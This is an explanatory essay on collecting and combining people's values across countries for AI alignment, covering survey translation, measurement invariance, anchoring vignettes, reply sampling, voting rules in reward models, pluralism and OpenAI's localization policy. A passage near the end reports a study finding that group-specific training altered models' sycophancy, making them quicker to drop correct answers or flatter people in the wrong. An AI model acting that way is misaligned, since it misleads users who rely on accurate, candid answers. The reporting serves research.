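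A study's language requirements can exclude people in ways that may not be obvious from a list of the languages it used. PRISM and OpenAI's study both required English, and in many countries English speakers tend to be more educated and more urban. Translating the questions is not enough if the researchers' tools work badly in the language of the answers. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held discussion groups online and face to face, which let it reach people a website would have missed. But speech recognition software such as OpenAI's Whisper struggled to transcribe Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, all major languages there. Researchers can pay people to transcribe the recordings, but this adds to the cost of including groups that are already expensive to recruit. Another team, Ubuntu-AI, tried to give people a better reason to take part by building a platform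 that pays African artists and designers for teaching AI systems about their work.

Even when a study can reach people, some of them can't safely answer candidly. PRISM asked participants to discuss something controversial in their own country, and OpenAI asked them to rank replies about homosexuality. In a country that punishes gay people or critics of the government, a sensible participant might give the approved answer or skip the question, which would make the approved view look more popular than it is. PRISM replaced names with codes, and Anthropic removed identifying details before its researchers analysed the interviews. These steps protect participants from people who read the data later, but not from a relative or police officer who looks at their phone.

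Pollsters can address part of this problem with a randomised response survey, in which each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so a "yes" doesn't show what any one person thinks. If half the people must say yes and the overall share of yes answers is $y$, the true rate is $2y - 1$. When 65 percent say yes, about 30 percent hold the view. The margin of error roughly doubles, but is still acceptable in a survey of thousands. The method suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether a chatbot may discuss homosexuality with a user who asks about it, but not an open interview, where the reasons people give can identify them. It also depends on participants trusting that the coin toss protects them, and those with the most to fear may not take part.

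## How can answers from different countries be compared?

Researchers might ask people in two countries how offensive it is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), for a chatbot to tell a user bluntly that his business plan will fail. If the average is 3.4 in one country and 2.6 in the other, people in the first country may mind bluntness more. But the gap could also arise because their word for "offensive" is milder, because they use high numbers more readily, or because they told the interviewer what they thought she wanted to hear. Recruiting more people won't separate these explanations, and a developer who ignores them could soften the model's replies to users in the first country because of how a word was translated.

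### Translating the questions

Large international surveys often use team translation. Two translators work separately, then go over their drafts with a reviewer who knows what each question should measure. Where the drafts differ, the original is often ambiguous. One translator of "The AI should respect the user's family" may pick a verb that means being polite about the family, while the other picks one that means deferring to it. An English-speaking team might never notice the ambiguity.

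The team then tries the draft on a few people. In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks them to put each question in their own words and explain how they reached their answer. This can expose misreadings that occur even when the translation is correct. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) examined surveys in which people rated the pain of fictional patients. For the patient in the worst pain, only 14 percent of Mexican respondents chose the category "Extreme/Cannot do", compared with 49 percent of respondents in other countries. The researchers suspect that many Mexicans took "cannot do" to mean that they could not answer the question.

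Machine translation is much cheaper than a translation team. For the multilingual survey in *RealityTest* (2026), a model translated the material and then translated it back into English without seeing the original. A researcher checked that the meaning had survived, and participants rated the quality of the translation. Back-translation catches lost or reversed meanings, but an idiom translated word for word can return to perfect English and still puzzle Hindi readers. Participants' ratings help here, though people can't report a misreading they are unaware of. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian opinion surveys, used human translators because its researchers expected machines to miss social context.

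*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the official Spanish and French versions of a political questionnaire with machine translations, using language models rather than people as respondents. The differences between languages were largely the same with either translation, but a single model's result on a single scale still depended on which one the researchers used. If people react similarly, machine translation is good enough for finding broad patterns but risky for deciding whether support in one country is above or below a cut-off.

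### Habits of answering

People also differ in how they answer, whatever the question. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, mention the habits of agreeing with any statement and of choosing the ends of the scale.

Researchers can estimate the habit of agreeing by also asking about the opposite statement. Let $a$ be the share of people who agree with anything, and $s$ the support for a statement among everyone else. Then

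$$\text{agree with statement} = a + (1-a)s, \qquad \text{agree with opposite} = a + (1-a)(1-s)$$

and the two add up to $1 + a$. Suppose 65 percent of people in one country agree that a chatbot should be blunt about bad plans, and 65 percent agree that it should not. The sum is 1.3, so $a$ is 30 percent and real support is 50 percent. In another country, 50 percent agree with each statement, so $a$ is zero and real support is again 50 percent. Either statement alone would have shown a 15-point gap. The calculation assumes that everyone without the habit agrees with exactly one of the two statements, so people with no opinion would distort it.

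Votes on separate statements, as in Collective Constitutional AI, can be skewed by people's habit of agreeing with any statement. If 80 percent of each of two opinion groups agree with a statement, its group-aware consensus is 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), below that study's cut-off of 0.723. But if 30 percent of each group agree with anything and 80 percent of the rest support the statement, 86 percent of each group will vote for it, which raises the score to 0.74 and makes the statement a rule.

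Ranking four replies avoids both habits, since nobody can agree with all of them or put them all at the top. But a ranking doesn't show how strongly people feel. Someone who finds all four offensive and someone who finds all four acceptable can put them in the same order. People can also still favor the reply they think the researchers approve of.

### Does a question measure the same thing everywhere?

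Measurement invariance is the property that a question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every group asked. To test it, researchers need several questions about one underlying value, such as four about how much people want plain speaking from a chatbot. They model person $i$'s answer to question $j$ in country $c$ as

$$y_{ij} = \tau_{jc} + \lambda_{jc}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\eta_i$ is how strongly the person holds the value and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The loading $\lambda_{jc}$ is how much the answer rises when $\eta_i$ rises by one unit, and the intercept $\tau_{jc}$ is the expected answer when $\eta_i$ is zero. Researchers then test three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

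| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect the value | Whether the value exists in a similar form, but no scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships, such as whether older people hold the value more strongly |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | National averages |

Suppose people in two countries want plain speaking equally, but one of the four questions sounds harsher in the second country's language and gets answers 0.8 points lower there. The second country's average over the four questions will then be 0.2 points lower. Any claim such as "Brazilians want more of this than Americans" requires scalar invariance, the level that rules out differences caused by the questions in this way.

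Scalar invariance is the level of measurement invariance that surveys of many countries most often fail to reach. It requires every intercept to match in every country, so one misleading translation in one of 60 countries is enough to break it. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, a widely used questionnaire on human values reached metric but not scalar invariance across the countries of the European Social Survey. *Life satisfaction around the world* tested a well-known scale in 65 nations, and in six of them compared people who had answered in different languages. Scalar invariance failed in all six, including India and Canada, though in three it came close. So even two language versions used within one country may not give comparable averages.

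*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* describes several ways to compare countries after a failed invariance test. Under partial invariance, researchers compare averages if at least half the questions work the same way everywhere, and let the others differ. Approximate invariance allows small differences on every question, and works best when these cancel out. Alignment estimates national averages without requiring questions to work in exactly the same way everywhere. In World Values Survey data from 60 countries, it gave reasonably precise averages for support for a liberal idea of democracy, although the standard test had failed.

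Some researchers think the tests themselves are at fault. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that failures arise largely from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. For example, if half of a country's people accept each of two statements, the correlation between their answers can be as high as 1. If half accept one statement and 95 percent accept the other, it cannot exceed 0.23, even if everyone understands both statements. Countries with different averages can therefore show different correlations, which the test may count as a difference in meaning. Welzel and Inglehart, who devised the cultural map, both co-wrote the paper, so they have a stake in the answer. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of its key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. Welzel,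 Kruse and Brunkert (2023) defend those arguments in *Against the Mainstream*. The arithmetic is a good reason not to treat every failed test as proof of misunderstanding, but it doesn't show that people understood the questions alike.

A more immediate problem for value elicitation is that most studies can't run these tests. Participants vote once on a statement such as "The AI should be respectful", and one question doesn't provide enough information to separate $\tau$ from $\eta$.

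### Fixed examples as a yardstick

Anchoring vignettes work with a single question. Researchers ask everyone to rate the same examples along with the item being studied, then use the example ratings to correct for how each person uses the scale.

Suppose Ana rates the blunt reply 4 for offensiveness and Bo rates it 3. Both also rate a fixed example, in which a chatbot calls a user's poem childish. Ana gives the example 5 and Bo gives it 2. Ana therefore finds the blunt reply less offensive than the example, while Bo finds it more offensive, which reverses the order of their original ratings. In the simplest version of King and colleagues' method, researchers replace each person's rating of the reply with 1 if it is below their rating of the example, 2 if it is equal and 3 if it is above. With $J$ examples in an agreed order, there are $2J + 1$ possible positions.

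King and colleagues first used the method to ask how much say people had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. They surveyed 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, where voters had recently voted out the ruling party in a free election. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans. Everyone also rated five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water, from Alison, whose candidate was about to win an election, down to Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than Moses. When self-ratings were adjusted for how each respondent rated the fictional people, Mexicans had more say, in line with what was known about the two political systems.

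The method needs two assumptions. Response consistency means a person uses the scale the same way to rate the examples as to rate the thing measured. Vignette equivalence means everyone sees a given example as showing the same level of the quality, apart from random error.

Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues tested both assumptions on health vignettes with data from 52,388 people in ten countries. Response consistency mostly held where they could check it against measured eyesight and mobility, though not for Russians' eyesight. Vignette equivalence failed in all eight areas of health. Although a sample that large can detect trivial failures, these were not trivial. The placement of the same pain description often differed between countries by one to three standard deviations. Depending on the area of health, only 44 to 70 percent of respondents put the five vignettes in the expected order. Equivalence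 did hold for a few pairs of countries in some areas, such as France and the Netherlands for sleep. More detailed descriptions might help people interpret the vignettes the same way, but *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* warns that detail can also make a fictional patient harder to identify with, which threatens response consistency.

For chatbot replies, response consistency is easier to believe because Ana and Bo are rating two pieces of text rather than comparing themselves with a stranger. Vignette equivalence is harder to defend. Moses has no vote whoever reads about him, but how offensive an insult to a poem is depends on the reader. If people in Bo's country really mind such insults less, the correction removes that difference in values along with the difference in how people use the rating scale. Researchers can still conclude that Bo minds the blunt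 reply more than the insult and Ana doesn't, but they need reason to think the insult bothers both equally before concluding that Bo minds the blunt reply more than Ana does.

### Replies that nobody gets to choose

Preference data are also limited because people can choose only among the replies researchers show them. The usual way to get four replies is to run a model four times. Because each run is independent, the model tends to give its most common kind of answer every time, which is why only 15 percent of Zhang and colleagues' sets of four included a traditional reply. If a traditional reply were equally likely in every run, its chance would be about 4 percent, since $1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$. For 60 percent of sets to include one, each set would need 23 runs, or more if the chance varied between requests, which is too many replies for anyone to read. Raising the temperature, the setting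 that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably help either, because it can vary the wording without varying the values.

Zhang and colleagues instead used negatively correlated sampling, which makes a reply less likely to appear if a similar one is already in the set. The procedure is simple:

1. Researchers take a user's request and give it to one model.
2. They ask the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", all in a single output. They don't say which values.
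3. The model writes each reply with the earlier ones in view, so after a secular reply it is more likely to try something else.
4. Software splits the output into four replies, and participants choose between them.

This raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented reply from 30 to 53 percent. The models could evidently write such replies but seldom did so by default.

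To see whether the added variety helped with training, the researchers built three versions of the PRISM data. One had independent replies from a single Llama model, one had PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and one had negatively correlated replies from the single Llama. They then tried four methods of steering models toward each end of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions: putting ten examples in the prompt, training on the chosen replies, training on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, and reinforcement learning. With independent replies, even from 21 models, none of the methods worked well, and the models adapted through training beat the original in about half of comparisons, as expected by chance. With negatively correlated replies, all four methods worked better, and the models adapted through training won roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons.

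In this experiment GPT-4o, rather than a person, picked the preferred replies according to a given value and later judged the results. This is a fair way to test whether a dataset contains enough contrast to learn from, but it doesn't show that the models learned what traditional people want. The replies GPT-4o picked as traditional could be caricatures, like the earlier model's portrayal of Russians. And if Llama writes traditional replies less well than secular ones, people may reject them for their quality, which would look like a rejection of their values.

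The researchers used the method to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset in which people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons. For each opening request, participants saw three negatively correlated replies and an ordinary one from Llama.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
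| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per participant | 6 | 26 |
| People judging the same request | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 requests |

The last row matters most for comparing countries because a Brazilian and an Indian can judge the same replies, which PRISM's design rarely allowed. Participants also explained 44 percent of their choices in writing. However, the researchers hired participants through a data-labelling platform, and even the subset of 2,215 people is balanced only on age, gender and ethnicity. The dataset is therefore better for studying how people disagree than for estimating how many people in India hold a view. It also leaves out people in all other countries, and adding them would be expensive at $28 to $90 an hour.

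### Interviews without interviewers

AI interviewers may be able to collect open-ended answers at the cost of a survey, as in Anthropic's 81,000 interviews. In a pilot for *AInterviewer* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to chat with either a trained human interviewer or an AI. The AI interviews produced significantly more text because the AI wrote its questions faster. The human interviews scored slightly higher for specific detail, 3.8 against 3.5, but the difference could be due to chance. These results are encouraging for routine interviews, though a small pilot could easily miss a real loss of detail.

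*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, finds them most promising where follow-up questions matter little, and for sensitive subjects such as money or sexuality, where people may give a human interviewer the answer that sounds respectable. Value elicitation is also sensitive, but it relies on follow-up questions, which often reveal what people mean by words such as "respectful". An AI interviewer could also introduce distortions that vary by country. It may transcribe some languages badly, or follow up on a remark about independence but not on one about duty. People may also be more polite about AI when an AI interviews them.

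*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) had assistants impersonate difficult respondents before the study began, and had two trained people check the machine's coding of the answers. A study in several countries would need both checks in each language. Researchers could also give the same topics to several AI interviewers, as *InterviewPlayground* (2026) did with five interviewers and 450 people. If a gap between answers from Brazil and India changed with the interviewer, researchers could not safely attribute it to values.

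### Simulated respondents

The cheapest option is to replace interviews with silicon sampling, in which researchers describe a person to a language model, for example a 45-year-old teacher in Portugal, and record the model's answers as if that person had given them. Some evidence supports this method. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's predictions of the effects in 70 experiments correlated at 0.91 with the real effects. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that training models on real national results made them better at predicting answers to a survey that was not in the training data.

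Simulation works less well for value elicitation. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compares simulated and real answers to 42 questions in 30 European countries. The match with national results was moderate and uneven, and averaging the neighbouring countries' results came closer. Averaging would be less useful in regions with few surveys, but a model would also have less data to learn from there.

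Simulated people also disagree with one another less than real people do. This is a serious fault when a developer wants to find rules that most people accept, because the simulation could show a consensus that doesn't exist. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reviews other faults. In one benchmark, models overestimated how well a person's identity predicts their attitudes. In a Lithuanian study, the averages were plausible, but the pattern of responses was distorted and the tendency to agree had shifted. Simulation can therefore reintroduce the response styles and failures of invariance that researchers hoped to avoid. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) adds that the problem of comparability arises twice when a model trained mainly on English is questioned in Lithuanian.

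A more defensible use is to combine simulated answers with real ones. Researchers interview $n$ people, simulate the same people and many others, and correct the simulated average by the error they observe:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{s}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{y}_n - \bar{s}_n)$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{all}}$ is the average simulated answer, and $\bar{y}_n$ and $\bar{s}_n$ are the real and simulated averages for the people interviewed. If those people are a random sample, the correction removes the simulation's bias on average. The gain in precision depends on the correlation $\rho$ between each person's real and simulated answers. With the best weighting of the simulated answers, $n$ interviews give at most the precision of $n/(1-\rho^2)$ interviews without simulation. For 1,000 interviews, that limit is nearly 2,800 at a correlation of 0.8 but only about 1,100 at 0.3. The title of *Silicon Samples Match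 the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) suggests that the lower figure may be nearer the truth. Researchers can learn the correlation for a new question in a new country only by interviewing people there.

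## How should answers from many countries shape one model?

Even if answers from every country were comparable, a developer could not work out from them alone how one model should behave. Where countries disagree, someone has to decide how much weight to give each country's answers and what the model should do for people whose views are outweighed.

### Three ways to count three countries

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to do about her father, who can no longer live alone. Suppose also that researchers ask people in three invented countries whether the chatbot should bring up care homes by default.

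| Country | People | Users | Support for the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,400 million | 100 million | 40% |
| Q | 330 million | 200 million | 70% |
| R | 10 million | 5 million | 80% |

If $w_c$ is country $c$'s weight and $p_c$ is its support for the default, overall support is $\sum_c w_c p_c$. This comes to 45.9 percent if the weights follow population, 60.3 percent if they follow the number of users, and 63.3 percent if each country counts equally. The same answers therefore give the default a majority under the last two weightings but not under the first.

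Users have a strong claim to be counted because they receive the replies. But user numbers change, and they partly reflect which countries got cheap internet access first. If P's users grew from 100 million to more than 415 million, still under a third of its people, the default would lose its majority among users even if nobody changed their opinion. A developer who weights by today's users may therefore base the rules for P's future users mostly on opinions in Q.

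Weighting by population avoids this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It starts from everyone whom a system will affect, which would include the father even if he has never used a chatbot. However, this default may never affect most of P's 1.3 billion non-users, who would outvote the people it does affect.

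Weighting countries equally treats each one as a community with its own institutions and preserves the influence of small countries. R has under 2 percent of the users, so its opinion hardly matters if every user counts the same. But equal country weights count each resident of R 140 times as much as each resident of P. Conitzer and colleagues point out that weighting people unequally violates anonymity, the democratic norm that swapping two people's ballots should not change the result, though they leave open whether this norm should apply to AI. Weighting countries by the square root of their population, a compromise sometimes proposed for international bodies, gives 51.4 percent here.

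A developer could instead protect whichever group would be served worst. With the default, 60 percent of people in P would get behaviour they didn't support, and without it, 80 percent of people in R would, so the developer would choose the default. But if 90 percent of a religious minority in Q oppose the default, counting that minority as a group reverses the decision. Whoever chooses the groups can therefore change the outcome by adding one.

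Each of these choices favours some people over others, so a developer should pick one before seeing the answers and also publish the results the other choices would have produced.

### How much the losing side minds

Support percentages don't show how strongly people feel. If people rate replies instead, a developer can decide how much to care about low ratings. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of formulas for this. If $j_i$ is group $i$'s rating of a reply and there are $n$ groups, the reply's overall score is

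$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$, and a higher value gives more protection to the group with the lowest rating. Suppose a cautious reply gets 6 out of 10 in countries P, Q and R, while a franker reply gets 3 in P and 9 in Q and R.

| $\alpha$ | Cautious reply | Franker reply |
|---|---|---|
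| 0 (ordinary average) | 6 | 7 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 6 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Infinity (lowest rating only) | 6 | 3 |

The franker reply wins when $\alpha$ is 0 or 1 and loses when it is 2. Group-aware consensus ranks statements in exactly the same order as the geometric mean, so Collective Constitutional AI in effect set $\alpha$ to 1.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* why the usual preference data can't support such a choice. If each person compares two replies once and the votes split evenly, everyone might be nearly indifferent, or two camps might each detest the other's favourite. A developer who wants to avoid polarising replies needs to know which is true. Under some assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell, and this adds little to a survey.

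### The vote inside preference data

A developer who trains a reward model on preference data without setting country weights implicitly weights each country by the number of comparisons its residents made. If 60 percent of the comparisons come from one country, that country has 60 percent of the influence.

The training also applies a particular voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every reply, the standard Bradley-Terry method ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another randomly chosen candidate. This rule favours replies that many people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate, which may suit a model with users in many countries. Critics object that it rewards bland options.

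Other reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same votes. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options, which could be three replies to the woman's question.

| People | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, picks C with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Yet majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every reply loses to another head-to-head. A third rule, ranked pairs, breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, and picks B.

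Adding a near-duplicate reply can also change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a reply that assumes the family will care for the father (F) to one that recommends a care home (H), so F wins. The researchers then add a second care-home reply that everyone finds slightly clumsier than H. F still wins 60 percent of its comparisons, but H wins 40 percent against F and 100 percent against the new reply. H's average is 70 percent, so H now wins. This matters for international data because a model tends to write several versions of the same kind of reply unless it is told to vary them. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, though someone must decide how similar two replies have to be to count as close.

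Reward models in practice use the same parameters to score every reply, so they don't set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one reply below another even when every rater preferred the first. A developer should therefore check the finished model on the points where all countries agreed.

### What to do with disagreement

Voting rules like these mostly produce a single compromise. For the woman's question, this might be a reply that lists some options and suggests she talk to her family. A single compromise treats every user alike and is easy to test and explain. But it may not satisfy a user who wants help finding a care home, or one who finds the idea of a care home insulting.

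A model could also set out several views in one reply. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. The model would say that some people think children should look after their parents at home and others think professional care is kinder to everyone, then explain what each choice demands of the family. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing the views with voting rules that elect several winners, like those used to elect a parliament. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to write such replies. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

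It is hard to decide which views the model should include. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A view with 2 percent support in Q and 30 percent in P could be included or left out, depending on which population the developer considers. If the developer includes too many views, the model gives bad ideas the same standing as good ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that models do this poorly. A user who wants a quick answer may also not want a list of views from around the world.

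Another option is steerable pluralism, in which the model adopts a particular perspective when given one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes both personalization and adapting to a culture in this category, but they differ in who determines the perspective. With personalization, the woman tells the model that her family would never consider a care home, or the model infers it from her earlier choices. With country-specific defaults, the developer assumes something about her because she lives in P.

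Personalization allows for disagreement within a country, but the model still needs a default for new users. A personalized model can also end up telling people only what they already believe, and Halpern and colleagues cite calls to limit personalization for that reason. For example, an exhausted daughter who says that good children never use care homes might benefit from hearing that respite care exists.

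Sorensen and colleagues' remaining type is distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as people in some population would. Ordinary alignment training seems to make models match populations less closely. In their tests, the distance between the answers of Google's Gemma and those of people in Japan rose from 0.33 before that training to 0.51 after it, where 0 is a perfect match. Matching a population is useful for simulating a survey, but it makes the advice a person gets depend on chance. In P, the model would mention care homes in 40 percent of conversations, so two sisters asking about the same father could get different replies.

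### Can a model learn what each group wants?

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, tested ways of training one model for many countries at once. The model predicted how people would split on survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA and earned a separate reward for its closeness to each country. The researchers combined the rewards by averaging them, by using only the lowest, or by giving more weight to countries that the model had been serving badly. In this adaptive method, if $h_g$ is country $g$'s recent average reward, its weight is

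$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

If two countries are at 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 27 and 73 percent. When all countries are doing about equally well, the method is close to a plain average.

On these country data, the adaptive method had the highest average score and the best result for the worst-served country. With a version of Gemma, its average score was 0.861 and its lowest was 0.843. Training only on the lowest reward helped the worst-served country less, perhaps because it ignores what the model could learn from the others. Protecting the worst-served country may therefore disadvantage the rest less than a single vote would suggest.

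This evidence is early because the models were small, with at most three billion parameters, and the task was predicting survey answers rather than giving advice. Many countries lacked answers to some questions, so Srewa and colleagues used another model's predictions as their target. Their results therefore show how well the method fits those predictions and, less directly, how well it fits the people.

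Other researchers have built a separate version of a model for each group. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted four small models to 13 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, women and people on low incomes. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the original models gave a group's own most common answer 29 percent of the time. Naming the group in the prompt raised this only to 30 percent, while the best training method raised it to 41 percent.

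The match improved for every group, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened, clearly so for politics, gender and marital status. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and equal amounts of training data roughly doubled that gap. If the same happens across countries, a developer who uses the same amount of training data for each could end up with local versions of quite different quality.

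The training also changed behaviour unrelated to the group's opinions. It affected sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily, and the changes differed from group to group. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking factual questions and then replying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They also showed the models posts by people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, to see whether the models would flatter them. A version trained on P's views about care homes might therefore also become quicker or slower to abandon a correct answer about medicine, and a developer who tested only its opinions would not notice.

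Mentioning a place in a prompt influences models' answers, but it has the least effect for places the models have learned least about. In *DiSCo* (2026), six models given a location cue scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on a test of cultural preference where guessing would score 0.25. The cue helped least for Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and Assam, where stronger prompting also had the least effect. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's internal activity makes its writing more local than prompting alone does. For Egypt and Israel, though, the results improved only when the prompt also named the country.

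These methods also depend on the answers researchers collected. For example, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses ratings from PRISM, which averaged no more than 25 participants per country outside the United States and Britain. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no training method can recover options that researchers never offered, or correct unrepresentative feedback or mislabeled groups.

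### OpenAI's rules for local versions

On 6 February 2026, OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, its policy on localization, which means adapting a shared model to a country's language, law and norms. The company says that few countries can build a frontier model themselves and that governments want more than a translated product. It therefore offers to adapt its global model through a programme called OpenAI for Countries.

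A local version may use local languages and accents, follow local laws, reflect cultural norms and values, and change the tone of replies. Some limits apply to every deployment. OpenAI will not let its models enable severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to erode participation in civic life.

OpenAI makes further promises for products that it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT:

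- Users will have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety.
- Localization will not override the binding rules of the Model Spec, and it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".
- If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected reply will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT will also identify anything added.

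The promise about omissions is the most useful of these, because a user who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere. But this second set of promises doesn't cover a government that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's models, and citizens there might never learn what their government removed.

The policy is less clear about values than about facts. Localization must not distort facts, such as how many care homes there are in P and what they charge, but it may reflect cultural norms, such as whether a good daughter would use one. A local ChatGPT could therefore give accurate prices and still present family care as the obvious choice. The Model Spec's rule on objectivity should limit this, because OpenAI promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT. The policy leaves open how a local version can reflect a country's values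 while keeping an objective point of view on questions that divide its residents.

OpenAI describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. It builds on ChatGPT Edu, which Estonia planned to introduce to tenth and eleventh graders from September 2025 (Johnson, 2025, *Estonia First to Welcome ChatGPT to Schools*). OpenAI reports that ChatGPT Edu reached more than 30,000 Estonian students, educators and researchers in its first year, and that a study with the University of Tartu and Stanford will follow the learning of 20,000 students. The study should show whether the tool helps people learn, but the pilot is an easy test of localization because governments and citizens rarely disagree about a mathematics syllabus.

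A harder test may be coming in the United Arab Emirates. Three days after OpenAI published the policy, eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) described a report by the news site Semafor that the company was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version for the country that would use the local dialect and restrict content to fit Emirati law and social values. If OpenAI releases such a version to consumers, anyone there will be able to check whether its replies disclose that content has been removed to comply with the law, and what that content was.

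### Hard cases for country-specific defaults

Country-specific defaults help fewer people than one might expect. In the invented example, 121 million of the 305 million users would get a default they don't support if the model brought up care homes everywhere. Giving P the opposite default would only reduce that number to 101 million, because 40 million people in P wouldn't support the new default. Persuading one in five of the original 121 million to change a setting would help more people. Country-specific defaults are most useful where countries differ greatly and people within each country largely agree, which they don't on many everyday requests.

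Dissenters and minorities may also have more at stake than the majority. A daughter in P who can't cope any longer has probably heard the case for family care from everyone she knows. If her chatbot repeats it, she loses one of the few places where she might have heard a different view. This default was meant to help people who don't think to ask, which weakens the reply that it is only a starting point and that she can ask about care homes.

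It can be unclear which country's answers should shape a model's defaults for migrants and travellers. Suppose a nurse from country P works in country Q and asks a model about care for her father, who still lives in P. Her internet address is in Q, but she writes in P's language and needs facts about care homes near her father. Her own views may match those of either country or neither. If the model's defaults depended on her location, a weekend visit to P would change the advice she gets about her father.

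Much of this difficulty comes from treating location as a clue to everything. Location is a good guide to the applicable law, the emergency number and local service prices, though the model should still check whom the question concerns. But it is a poor guide to values, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. Location cues worked badly even in Northern Nigeria and Assam, which are only parts of countries. The model can instead ask the nurse what her family would want. A developer who doesn't want to burden users with questions could use opinion in P to decide which options the model mentions first, as long as the model doesn't leave any out.

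Conitzer and colleagues suggest dividing people differently, by collecting opinions first and then grouping those who agree, wherever they live. A user in P who favours care homes would share a version with like-minded people in Q. These groups match people's values better than countries do, but they can separate people who have to live together. Conitzer and colleagues worry about unnecessary division and about conflict between AI systems that pursue different goals. If the daughter and her brother get assistants from different groups, the assistants may make their argument worse.

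Finally, a government may claim to speak for its residents. P's government might ask for a default that favours family care and call it respect for tradition, when its real reason is that care homes are expensive to subsidise. It could cite the survey, in which 60 percent of residents don't support mentioning care homes unprompted, but that doesn't mean they want the model to argue against care homes. A developer can ask residents directly, although an organised group may try to sway the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people honestly rate a reply 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4 by answering 0. The median is 6 either way, so a developer that fears such campaigns should prefer medians.

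### Law and self-government

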